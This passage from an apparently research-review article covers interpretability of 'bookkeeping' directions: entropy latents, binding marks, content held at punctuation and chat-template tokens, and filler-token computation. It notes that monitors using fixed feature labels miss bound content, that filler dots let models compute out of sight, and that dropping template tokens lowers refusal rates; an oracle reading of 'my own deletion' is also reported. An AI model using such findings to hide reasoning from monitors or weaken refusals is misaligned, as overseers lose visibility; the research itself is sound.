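Some later tokens also receive a lot of attention, and from about layer 13 their activations lie much more in the dark directions than the average token's do. But these activations don't point in the same direction as the first token's, and Cancedda leaves open whether the tokens are additional sinks.

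### Null-space latents

If the near-null space holds such long vectors, an SAE has to use some of its latents to reconstruct them. Sun and colleagues looked for these latents at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B as part of their work on dense latents. For each latent, they measured the share of the encoder vector's length that lies in the space spanned by the unembedding's last ten singular directions. This share was below 0.2 for 99.6 percent of the dictionary's approximately 16,000 latents. Most of the remaining 65 or so were dense. The cut-off is low enough that a latent can pass it even if most of its encoder vector lies outside that space.

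Sun and colleagues took the latents with a share above 0.3 and replaced the activation's value along each latent's direction with a constant. Doing this for latent 14325 changed the output entropy far more than doing it for the others or for 50 random latents. Latents 14325 and 13748 form an opposite pair, and their combined activity closely follows the model's output entropy from token to token. Ablating the pair lowered entropy. The effect was much smaller, but still present, when the rescaling was frozen.

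Some of the other aligned latents had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues suggest these may track something else, possibly the sink signal.

The entropy pair is the purest case of bookkeeping so far. Checking it requires running the model and computing the entropy of its output. The passages that activate null-space latents show no clear pattern, because the signal doesn't correspond to anything in the text.

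A common shortcut for interpreting a latent is to list the tokens whose scores it raises most. For null-space latents, the list mostly contains under-trained tokens. Any direction produces a ranking of tokens, even when the differences between scores are tiny. Someone relying on this list might label latent 14325 "strange fragments" and miss its main effect, which comes from rescaling that isn't reflected in the list.

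### Close choices between tokens

Rescaling alone cannot change which token ranks first. But *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating entropy neurons, in models with up to 8 billion parameters, changes whether an answer comes from the prompt or from what the model learned in training. The shift was larger than in about 99 percent of control ablations. The paper interprets the neurons as inhibiting copying. This fits their response to repetition, but it is a broader role than adjusting confidence.

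A small direct effect on the scores could explain this. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives the example "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" may be equally likely. Raising one score by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 changes the split from 50–50 to 73–27. The same change to two implausible tokens has no noticeable effect. Measured across the whole vocabulary, both changes look equally small, so a direction with a small average effect can still change which of the leading candidates is most likely.

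Xu tested the least amplified 5 percent of directions in ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, with the rescaling frozen. Replacing an activation's component in these directions with its mean moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but changed the predictions several times as much on average. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra prediction error.

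These directions also contain information about which prediction the model favors. Xu replaced their content in one document with their content from a second document, chosen so that the model's top prediction there was its runner-up in the first. In almost every model, this moved the prediction for the first document towards the runner-up more than random replacements did.

So "null space" is a misleading name for the band as a whole. But the band is much wider than the space that entropy neurons use. In Llama 2 7B, a 5 percent band would contain about 205 directions, while Stolfo and colleagues counted only the last 40 as null space, and Sun and colleagues used ten in Gemma. The information about close choices may lie mostly in the rest of the band.

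## Directions that take their meaning from the context

Some directions stand for something different in each text, unlike a count of 42 characters, which always means the same thing. For example, to answer a question about Bob after reading "Alice lives in Paris; Bob lives in Rome," a model must record which city goes with which name. It can't have learned this in training, because the sentence could just as well have put Alice in Rome, so the information has to be in the activations.

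A language model has to track which things in a text belong together, which researchers call the binding problem. It can do this by putting one mark on "Alice" and "Paris" and another on "Bob" and "Rome". The mark on "Rome" then means only "second pair", and in the next text the same mark might connect a colour to a shape.

### Exchanging the marks

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found such marks in two families of open models, LLaMA and Pythia. They proposed that the activation at a name or a place is the sum of a content vector and a binding vector:

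activation at the k-th name = f(name) + b(k)

activation at the k-th place = g(place) + c(k)

Here f depends only on the name, g only on the place, and b and c only on k, the number of the pair. In the example, the activation at "Rome" is g(Rome) + c(2). To answer where Bob lives, the model selects the place whose c term has the same k as the b term at "Bob".

"How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?" tests this in LLaMA 30B on texts that name two people and the countries whose capitals they live in, for example France for Alice and Thailand for Bob. Averaging over many texts cancels out the differences between particular countries, so the mean activation at the second country minus the mean at the first estimates c(2) − c(1), the difference between the marks that link each country to its person. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" swaps the marks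 without changing the countries. The model should then place Alice in Bangkok.

| Marks exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| On the countries | 0% | 3% |
| On the names | 0% | 1% |
| On both | 97% | 99% |
| On both, with random vectors of the same length | 97% | 100% |

An answer is "correct" if it matches the original text. The score compares only the two possible answers from the text, so a score near zero means the model gave the other person's city. Swapping both sets of marks restores the original pairs, and accuracy recovers.

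The marks aren't simply token positions. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information that attention uses so that the activations for the two names swapped positions, the answers hardly changed. Presumably the model assigns the marks by order of mention and then relies only on them.

Marks from one task also work in another, though less accurately. In texts with three pairs, where chance is 33 percent, the researchers erased the marks and inserted ones estimated elsewhere. Accuracy was 88 percent with marks from the same task, 71 percent with marks from questions about coloured shapes, and 47 percent with marks from a task whose answers take several tokens. Exchanging marks worked better in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task in which the model binds by another mechanism.

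They also found that mixtures of marks still work as marks if they are far enough apart. When two marks are close together, accuracy falls to about 50 percent, the same as guessing.

Neural networks seem to develop such marks when their training data are too varied for shortcuts. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the next word should be "tall", but with arbitrary tokens for words and new pairs in every sequence. Swapping the marks flipped the answer in 100 percent of trials when any token could be a name or an attribute. The figure fell to 44 percent when each token kept the same role in training, and to 23 percent with a vocabulary of only five tokens. A network without attention also reached 100 percent, so the marks don't depend on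 the transformer's design, at least in a task this simple.

### Looking back for the answer

Feng and Steinhardt left open how the model finds the matching mark. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this process, mainly in Llama 3 70B, using stories about two characters. In one story, Bob fills one opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The model must then answer a question about what one of them believes a container holds.

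On this account, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. These marks are called ordering IDs, a term from earlier work by Dai, Heinzerling and Inui. The model copies the marks of Carla and her container to the token "coffee", which already has the mark "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model also copies their marks to the last token of the prompt. Attention from that last token finds the earlier token with the same marks and retrieves "second drink". A second search uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee".

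Prakash and colleagues call each search a lookback. The last token holds a pointer, and the earlier token holds a matching address alongside a payload, the information to bring back. This revises the original account, in which each pair shared one mark. Instead, the marks for a whole group come together at one token, and the model finds the answer in two steps.

Their best evidence is that copying an activation from one prompt to another can produce an answer that is correct for neither. In the first prompt's story, about Bob and Carla, the first drink was beer and the second was coffee, and the correct answer was "coffee". In the second prompt, the correct answer was "tea", the first drink in its story. The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the second prompt into the first. When they copied it from a layer after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they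 copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", because they had transferred the reference "first drink". For almost twenty layers, the activation specifies which drink is the answer without containing the drink itself.

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model creates another mark for that relation. A third lookback then supplies information about Carla's actions. That information probably includes Carla's ordering ID, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to determine this. The experiments also used only stories that the model answered correctly, so they don't show what happens when it answers incorrectly.

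*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that a belief the text states outright can reach the answer without a lookback, and that it ends up in the same part of the activation as a belief that needs one.

A lookback also doesn't require the model to keep a complete record of every pair at every token. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), each of two entities in a text has one colour in reality and another in a painting. At one entity's token, that entity's colours were only slightly easier to decode than the other's, and this advantage was gone after about 16 sentences of filler. The paper concludes that the model rereads a binding from its source when a question requires it.

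The marks may change within a text. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) considers stories in which two boxes swap contents. It proposes that the model updates the mark of the box in the question and then looks up the object, instead of rebuilding its record of all the boxes. If so, a box's mark depends on both the latest swap and the order in which the text introduced the boxes.

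### Long lists need more than order

Two characters are easy to tell apart by order, but twenty are not. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists and found that models combine three kinds of reference. They separated the three with pairs of texts like these:

- "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

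The answers are "tea" and "pie". The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second text into the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. The result depends on what the activation refers to:

| Mechanism | What the activation refers to | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The pair with Ann in it | ale |
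| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | pie |

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. This is plausibly because the marks for neighbouring groups lie too close together, which also made LLaMA guess in Feng and Steinhardt's experiment.

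The model needs the reflexive mechanism because attention only runs backward. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't include anything about tea, although the activation at "tea" can include information about Tim. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't search for a name whose activation includes tea. It first has to obtain a pointer to "Tim" and then follow it.

This pointer is easy to confuse with the answer itself. To distinguish them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took activations from a second text, whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the first, and copied them into the model's run on the first text. Copying the activation from just before retrieval didn't make the model answer "cod", because the first text had no "cod" for the pointer to retrieve. Copying the activation from one layer later did make the model answer "cod".

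They combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is greatest towards the middle of the list. Each bracket is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. The weights w₂ and w₃ vary with the group's place in the list.

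The formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A rule that always chose the group at position p scored 0.44, which is worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50). The emphasis on position in earlier studies was reasonable, since their strongest evidence came from texts with two or three groups.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but ran all ten tasks on only two of them. When they added 10,000 tokens of filler to the lists for Gemma, the positional signal nearly disappeared in the first half, except at the first group. The lexical mechanism also weakened. They suggest this could explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long inputs.

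Because of this mixture, only part of binding counts as bookkeeping. "Second pair" describes the text itself, but a lexical reference to Ann carries the name of someone the text is about.

### Information about the previous person

In the examples so far, each activation has held a reference to one group. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool," the activations at Bob's tokens also encode that Alice is tall. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found this in Qwen3 32B using 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters. Their probe could learn several ways to read the same trait and switch between them at each token.

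It learned one set of directions for the current character's trait and another for the previous character's. The two sets are nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. "Tall" therefore has at least two directions, one for the current character and one for the previous character, and neither specifies who that character is.

In conversations where the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, another set of directions represented characters that the current speaker had introduced earlier. During the assistant's turns, these directions represented the trait of a character the assistant had introduced, and during the user's turns, the trait of one the user had introduced. Someone who examined only the assistant's turns might label them "the assistant's character", but that label would be wrong during the user's turns.

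The model uses information about the previous character to answer only some questions. Bogdan and Lindsey replaced activations at the tokens of Bob, the character after Alice. This affected the answer to "Who came after Alice?" but had practically no effect when the model had to name the tall character or check whether anyone was tall. A probe can find Alice's height at Bob's tokens, but the model uses Alice's own tokens to answer the questions about height.

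The limitation causes errors when one token has to carry two bindings. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food," both verbs share the word "food". Qwen3 32B scored barely above chance on such sentences, and much larger open models often failed too. Most models were almost perfect when each person had a separate sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled the shared word most reliably, so they may bind in some other way, but nobody outside the companies can examine their activations.

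### Latents that follow the topic

The experiments on binding started from a hypothesis about what the model must represent. Sun and colleagues started instead from the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B, and found something similar while trying to explain them. Some latents in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text. When two latents point in opposite directions, one often takes over from the other when the topic changes.

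Latents 7541 and 2009 at layer 12 are a pair whose meaning depends on the context. In one text, 7541 was active on facts about a casino and 2009 on the search for a buyer. In another, 7541 was active on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference. Casinos and healthcare have no obvious connection that would explain why they share a latent.

Sun and colleagues asked a language model to explain latent 7541 from passages that activate it. The explanations were specific when five passages came from one text, such as a particular series of novels or the band Greta Van Fleet, but vague when the passages came from different texts, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

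To test whether such pairs influence what the model writes, the researchers had Gemma continue a text of at least 400 tokens. They removed the pair's direction from the activations and added it back at a fixed strength, pointing towards one latent or the other. Another language model compared each continuation with phrases from the same text that had activated the two latents. It decided which latent's phrases the continuation resembled more, or answered "unclear".

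For several pairs of latents, steering mostly changed the verdict in the intended direction. For latents 15275 and 11449 at layer 13, 81.5 percent of the changes were correct. In one text the pair tracked children's mental health and a podcast, and in another it tracked a restaurant chain's promotions and financial figures.

The researchers also repeated the comparison with phrases from other texts. The share of "unclear" verdicts rose from 4 to 71 percent for the pair 7541 and 2009, and from at most 5 percent to between 53 and 80 percent for the other ten pairs in this comparison.

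This rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because a continuation about healthcare will rarely resemble phrases about a rock band, whatever the latent represents. The successful steering is stronger evidence, because the same direction moved different texts towards different topics, each already present in its text.

Sun and colleagues caution that these directions might stand for general properties that are hard to recognize. If 7541 stood for something like "the main subject, as opposed to a side issue", steering towards it would also bring up casinos in one text and healthcare in another. They suggest only that these directions may keep track of which topic is active, and don't claim to have found a binding mechanism.

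The two explanations may be closer than they seem, because "second pair" is also a general property. It would look just as obscure to someone who compared "Rome", "Thailand" and "coffee" without knowing about the order. Researchers have swapped the pairs' marks and predicted the wrong answers that followed, but nobody has yet done an equivalent test on the topic latents, such as copying a latent's value from one text to another and predicting which topic the model switches to.

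### Why a fixed label fails

Researchers usually label a latent once and apply the label to every text. If 7541 does bind to the current topic, this procedure can't work. "Casino facts" would fit the first text but not the second, and more examples would only make the label vaguer. A binding vector can have an accurate fixed label, "second pair", but that label leaves out everything the vector refers to.

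These directions convey information about the world only by referring to other tokens in the text. To recover "Bob lives in Rome", an interpreter has to read the mark on "Bob", find the matching mark elsewhere in the text, and read the content of the token that carries it. A monitor that looks up each active feature in a list of fixed labels doesn't take these steps, so it can't recover where Bob lives.

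## Content stored at punctuation and formatting tokens

To continue a text correctly, a model has to track whether a quotation or bracket is still open, whether a code block has ended, and, in a chat, whose turn it is. A chat model receives the conversation as one text, in which a fixed template of special tokens separates the user's messages from the assistant's replies. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, sent harmful requests to three open models with and without the template tokens that follow the user's message. Without those tokens, the refusal rate fell from 96 to 59 percent in Llama 3 8B, from 98 to 81 percent in Qwen2 7B, and from 100 to 85 percent in Llama 2 7B.

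Part of this drop may come from a simple format error. If no marker closes the user's message, the model may continue the message instead of answering it. But tokens that look like formatting can also hold content, such as the mood of the clause before a comma or a bug in the function above a line break. A researcher who labels these tokens "punctuation" would miss that content, which is the opposite mistake to looking for subject matter in a feature that counts lines.

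### Sentiment at commas

An early example comes from Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They found that GPT-2 and Pythia models represent positive and negative sentiment mostly along a single direction. Some attention heads at the end of a prompt read the sentiment directly from words such as "loves" and "hates". Other heads first gather it at neutral tokens between those words and the end of the prompt, and later heads read it from there.

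To measure this, the researchers gave Pythia 2.8B short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the prompt ends with "John feels very". The model should assign a higher probability to "excited" if John loves parties and to "nervous" if he hates them. The researchers replaced the value vectors at some tokens with those from a story with the opposite preferences. They kept the attention weights fixed because the heads might otherwise have attended less to the altered tokens.

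| Tokens altered | Change in the model's preference for the right word |
|---|---|
| The phrase about parties and its comma | −75% |
| The phrase without its comma | −38% |
| The comma alone | −37% |

The comma mattered as much as the words before it. In a version with periods, the periods mattered more when the next part of the story was further away. When it followed immediately, altering the periods had 0.29 times the effect of altering the phrases. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each phrase, altering the periods had 1.15 times the effect.

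Tigges and colleagues also tested real film reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 percent, and removing it only at commas lowered it to 82 percent. Removing random directions made almost no difference. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with an average one lowered accuracy to 81 percent, barely below the result for removing sentiment alone. So sentiment seems to be nearly all that the commas contribute to this task.

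Attention only runs backward, so a comma at the end of a clause can take in the whole clause, which the early words can't. A comma also has little meaning of its own that the model would need to keep. But other tokens can store this kind of content too, so a token's place in the text may matter more than whether it is a comma. In GPT-2, heads gathered the sentiment of a short review at the word "movie" near the end, and in the party stories some of the sentiment went to the second mention of the character's name.

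(Where a period or newline is also an attention sink, any such content has to lie outside its massive values.)

### What happens without punctuation

If models store much of their context at punctuation, one should be able to recover the context from there. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, tested this by training a copy of a model to reconstruct a passage from the activations at its last token alone. Each token's score is

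Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ)

where eᵢ combines the activations at token i from all layers, and w₁ to wᵢ₋₁ are the tokens before it. A low score means that the copy reconstructed the earlier text well. In OPT, Phi and Llama models, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest average scores, and nouns had some of the highest. This shows where context is easiest to recover, which may not be where the model itself looks for it.

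The researchers then deleted punctuation from the prompts of the benchmarks MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and BABILong, which asks about a few facts scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated book text.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, no punctuation | BABILong, original | BABILong, no punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8% | 39.1% | 42.0% | 37.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.3% | 41.1% | 37.3% | 32.2% |
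| Llama 3 8B | 43.0% | 41.9% | 38.8% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.2% | 34.8% | 36.6% | 33.3% |

The losses are about 1 point on MMLU and 3 to 5 points on the long texts. This fits the growing effect of periods over distance, but it is weak evidence for storage. Deleting a period also removes the sentence boundary, which a human reader would miss too, and leaves text of a kind the model rarely saw in training. Razzhigaev and colleagues tried to rule out a loss of meaning by having GPT-4o delete only the punctuation and function words it judged unnecessary. Scores still fell, by 1.6 to 3.1 points on MMLU and 2.8 to 6.1 on BABILong. This makes lost meaning a less likely explanation, but the unfamiliar text could still explain the drop.

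Changing only the activations and not the text avoids both problems. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to answer logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Working on one layer at a time, they set either the activations at all periods and question marks to zero, or all the other activations. The punctuation is necessary at a layer if the model fails after the first change, and sufficient if the model still answers correctly after the second.

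In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the twelve layers. In a DeepSeek model, it was both in only one of 24 layers. In Gemma, it was sufficient in three layers but was never both. GPT-2's result depends mostly on the question mark, since the model could answer from the question mark alone in the last five layers. But the question mark is at the end of the prompt, where a model of this kind normally produces its answer, so any other final token might have worked as well.

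Chauhan and colleagues ran a cleaner test using periods. They took two puzzles, one beginning "Dave is nice." and the other "Ben is purple.", and copied the activation at the first period from the second puzzle into the first. They then asked whether Ben is purple. In the DeepSeek model, the answers matched the second puzzle about 20 percent of the time when the activation was copied at most layers, and about 60 percent at layer 4. Copying the activations of the sentence's words without the period became much less effective at the same layer, so the fact seems to move from the words to the period there. GPT-2 showed a similar but more gradual pattern. Copying had little effect in Gemma at any layer, so not all models do this.

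### Reading phrases from an activation

Those experiments looked for content that the researchers had put into the text. The oracle lens, a method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, doesn't require researchers to know what they are looking for. It extends the J-lens, which reads an activation as the single tokens it would make the model more likely to say. On an email scene involving blackmail, the J-lens can return only "black". The oracle lens returns short phrases, but it needs several trained parts.

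It starts with templates, which are directions for known words. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes passages that stop just before the word would come up naturally. The average activation at the end of these passages, compared with the average for all the other words, gives the direction for being about to say that word:

t(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ(w) − μ)

Here μ(w) is the average for the word w, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance, which measures how activations normally vary. Multiplying by the inverse, called whitening, reduces the influence of directions in which activations vary a lot. The small term λI keeps the inverse stable.

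Nobody could list all possible phrases this way, so the researchers trained one model, the reconstructor, to produce such a direction for any phrase. They then trained another, the oracle, to look at an activation and propose phrases. Its reward depends on how well the phrases' directions can be added up to rebuild the activation:

x ≈ c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + c₁₀r₁₀

where x is the whitened activation, each r is the reconstructor's direction for one phrase, and no c may be negative. The published examples mostly use ten phrases of four tokens each. This resembles what a sparse autoencoder does, except that every direction comes with words attached.

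In Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explain on average 31 percent of the whitened variance at tokens in the assistant's turns, so the readings leave out more than two thirds of it.

### Continuation and commentary

At most tokens, the phrases look like the text about to follow. At "for k" in some Python code, the oracle produced ", v in list(d.items()", a reasonable continuation of the line. At periods, newlines and the tags that close a message, the phrases often describe the situation instead.

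One prompt contains a Python function that deletes entries from a dictionary while looping over it, which makes the program stop with an error. At the spaces that indent "return" on the function's last line, the oracle's phrases included "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed". When the researchers let Haiku continue the text from the same point, it wrote "return d". The whitespace token therefore appears to contain a diagnosis of the code above it that the model doesn't write down.

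Another prompt contains an email announcing that an AI system will be wiped. At the email's timestamp, the oracle produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion", while Haiku's own continuations contained only text such as "2 hours ago".

*Verbalizable Representations* argues that this split "presumably" reflects the activations, because the oracle's reward depends only on reconstruction and its training never distinguishes delimiters from other tokens. The paper suggests more tentatively that directions for upcoming text may best fit most tokens, while directions for text about the situation may best fit delimiters. Its claim that the oracle is less likely to invent content than related methods is also only a suspicion. The paper shows the split through chosen examples, without counting how often it occurs, and finds it clearest with longer phrases.

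The wording of the phrases is probably less reliable than their subject. The reconstructor learned from phrases that Claude wrote as an assistant, and assistants often comment in the first person. "My own deletion" may therefore be the nearest available phrase for an activation that represents only the deletion of an AI system. This habit wouldn't explain why such comments cluster at delimiters, though, since the same oracle reads every token.

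Evidence from poetry makes the general idea more plausible. Before Claude writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, the J-lens can find the planned rhyme word at the newline. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that swapping that word for another changes the whole line. Nobody has reported an equivalent test for the comment on the buggy function, such as removing that direction at the indentation and checking whether Haiku can still explain the bug.

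### Harmfulness and refusal

The template tokens that follow a user's message are the same in every conversation, but the model's computation at these tokens still depends on the message because they can attend to all of it. Zhao and colleagues compared the activation at the last token of the user's request with the activation at the template's last token, a few positions later. Earlier work on refusal, including that of Arditi and colleagues in 2024, had concentrated on the later position.

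Usually, a model's judgement that a request is harmful and its decision to refuse can't be told apart, because it refuses the harmful requests and accepts the harmless ones. The informative cases are the mistakes. At each position, the researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then measured which average the activation h from a mistake was closer to:

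s(h) = cos(h, refused harmful) − cos(h, accepted harmless)

Cosine similarity, written cos, is 1 for vectors that point the same way. For a harmful request that the model accepts, s should be positive if the activation encodes harmfulness and negative if it encodes refusal. For a harmless request that the model refuses, the signs should be reversed.

At the last token of the request, the mistakes mostly fell on the side that matched their harmfulness, in all three models and at all layers. At the last token of the template, they fell on the side that matched what the model did, starting in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. Among all the positions checked, activations grouped by harmfulness most clearly at the end of the request.

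So between the last word of a request and the start of the reply, these models seem to shift from representing the request to representing how to respond to it. This fits the lower refusal rates without the template tokens, and a 2025 hypothesis by Leong and colleagues that models depend too heavily on these tokens when deciding whether to refuse. Again, the position may matter more than the token itself. The model produces the first word of its reply at the last template token, so any decision to refuse must be available there, whichever token the developers put there.

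### Dots that help with calculation

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer, give the model additional positions at which to compute. Unlike a comma or a template tag, they have no function in the text.

Early tests suggested that language models couldn't use this extra room. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced a model's written reasoning with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning the model had produced for the question, and found that the dots didn't improve its answers. An improvement would have suggested that written reasoning might help partly through computation that it doesn't show.

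Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use dots. They trained a Llama model with only 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the question is whether any three of them add up to zeros, digit by digit, if only the last digit of each sum counts:

xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod 10)

For example, the list 01, 10, 73, 27 has a solution, because the last three strings add up to 10 in both columns. Four strings make six pairs, so six dots give the model a place to store each pair's sum. The dot for 73 and 27 can hold 90. In the next layer, the model can use that dot to check whether the list contains 10, the string that completes the sum. At the token before the answer, the model then only has to check whether any dot has a match.

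The model solved the puzzle perfectly with dots, but without them it failed on the longer lists, even after five times as many training steps. In a second puzzle, which disguised the numbers until the end of the input, dots raised accuracy to 94 percent.

The model learned this method from training data that mixed sequences of dots with written solutions that spelled out all the pair sums. The steps in those solutions could be done in parallel. When the written solutions instead resembled ordinary reasoning, with each step depending on the last, the model didn't learn to use the dots.

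The number of layers also sets a theoretical limit on how many steps a model can carry out in sequence using dots. In written reasoning, each result becomes a new token, so the next step can start from it in the first layer. A dot doesn't pass on its result this way, so adding dots lets the model do more work in parallel without raising the limit on sequential steps. Pfau and colleagues describe this limit using TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Dots can help with more problems inside the class, but not with tasks outside it, such as working out the combined effect of a long series of reorderings.

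### Filler in larger models

In 2024, Pfau and colleagues thought that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. Larger models now do, without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, cite experiments by Ryan Greenblatt in which counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts from 18 to 34 percent. They ran their own tests on open models, with no written reasoning:

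| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 → 72% | – | – |
| Two facts added | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21 → 24% | 27 → 36% | 39 → 48% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70% | 69 → 75% | – |
| Equations | ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; find 3da − 79 | 31 → 61% | 18 → 36% | 31 → 46% |

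Filler made of dots, numbers or the alphabet helped about equally, while scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler helped only when it came after the question, and it stopped helping when it was very long. Not every large model benefits. Qwen3 480B improved slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

Brauer and colleagues applied the unembedding to activations from earlier layers at the filler positions and looked at which numbers scored highest. For tungsten and carbon, tungsten's atomic number, 74, should appear at the first few dots and carbon's, 6, further along. The sum appears only in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek got such a question wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, which means the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

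The researchers also tested whether the model's answer depends on what is stored at the dots. They took pairs of questions that differed only in the person, such as "Mozart's age at death plus 93", and copied the keys and values at 100 dots from the first question to the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking. The model gave that answer only 13 percent of the time, probably because it could still read the second question directly. In the task with two facts, copying just the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93 percent of the effect of copying all the filler. The contents of these positions are therefore specific to the question, unlike those of an attention sink.

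The calculation at the dots seems to differ from written reasoning. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as without filler, but spread over more positions. In written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This difference agrees with the theoretical limit, although it comes from a visual comparison on a single task. The researchers also chose tasks whose intermediate steps are easily recognised because they are single numbers or names. Using another language model, they recovered these values in 82 to 94 percent of cases without being told what to look for.

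Kimi K2.5 can also write the filler itself. Given a few examples and an instruction not to reason in words, it did so in 71 percent of attempts. In those attempts, 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 29 to 39 percent, and counting to 25 raised it to 46 percent. The examples showed it what to write, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would start doing this without a prompt.

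## How much of a model's vocabulary is bookkeeping

The cases so far come from researchers who looked for particular features, so they don't show how common bookkeeping is. The share depends on whether one measures it as a fraction of the entries in an SAE's dictionary, of the latents active on an average token, or of the variance of the activations (how much they differ from token to token).

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents. Ten do bookkeeping, and each of these is active on half of all tokens with a strength of 2. The other 990 stand for people, places and ideas, and each is active on 1 percent of tokens with a strength of 1. Bookkeeping is then 1 percent of the dictionary. But an average token activates 5 bookkeeping latents and 9.9 others, so bookkeeping supplies 34 percent of the activity. If the latents vary independently and point in perpendicular directions, a latent with strength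 s on a share p of tokens contributes

s² · p · (1 − p)

to the variance. That comes to 10 for all the bookkeeping latents and 9.8 for all the others, so bookkeeping accounts for about half of the variance.

### A census of one layer

Sun and colleagues give enough figures to count dictionary entries and estimate their activity in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B (layer 25). The dictionary has 16,384 latents, including 114 that raise or lower the scores of tokens that start with a particular letter.

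The 21 dense latents among these make up 20 percent of all dense latents in the layer, so there are about 105 in total, or 0.6 percent of the dictionary. Each is active on more than 10 percent of tokens, so an average token activates at least 10.5 of them.

| Latents in layer 25 | Number | Share of dictionary | Active on an average token |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dense latents | about 105 | 0.6% | at least 10.5 |
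| Dense null-space latents | about 42 | 0.3% | at least 4.2 |
| Dense first-letter latents | 21 | 0.1% | about 3 |
| Rarer first-letter latents | 93 | 0.6% | about 0.6 |

Among the published examples of first-letter latents, seven dense ones, for C, D, I, M, R, T and U, are active on 14 percent of tokens on average. Three rarer ones, for "br", "sl" and "cu", are active on 0.6 percent. If these examples are typical, the 21 dense latents supply about five times as much activity as the 93 rarer ones.

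The share of activity from dense latents depends on how many latents the SAE uses per token. Dense latents supply at least 10.5 percent of activity if the SAE uses 100 per token, and at least 21 percent if it uses 50. The true share is probably higher, because some dense latents are active on far more than 10 percent of tokens.

An active first-letter latent probably shifts the odds between candidates for the next token. It doesn't mean that the next token will start with that letter, since the latent for U is active on 11 percent of tokens and far fewer English words begin with U. The grouping isn't strictly by spelling, since the tokens that the "cu" latent affects most include "Kur".

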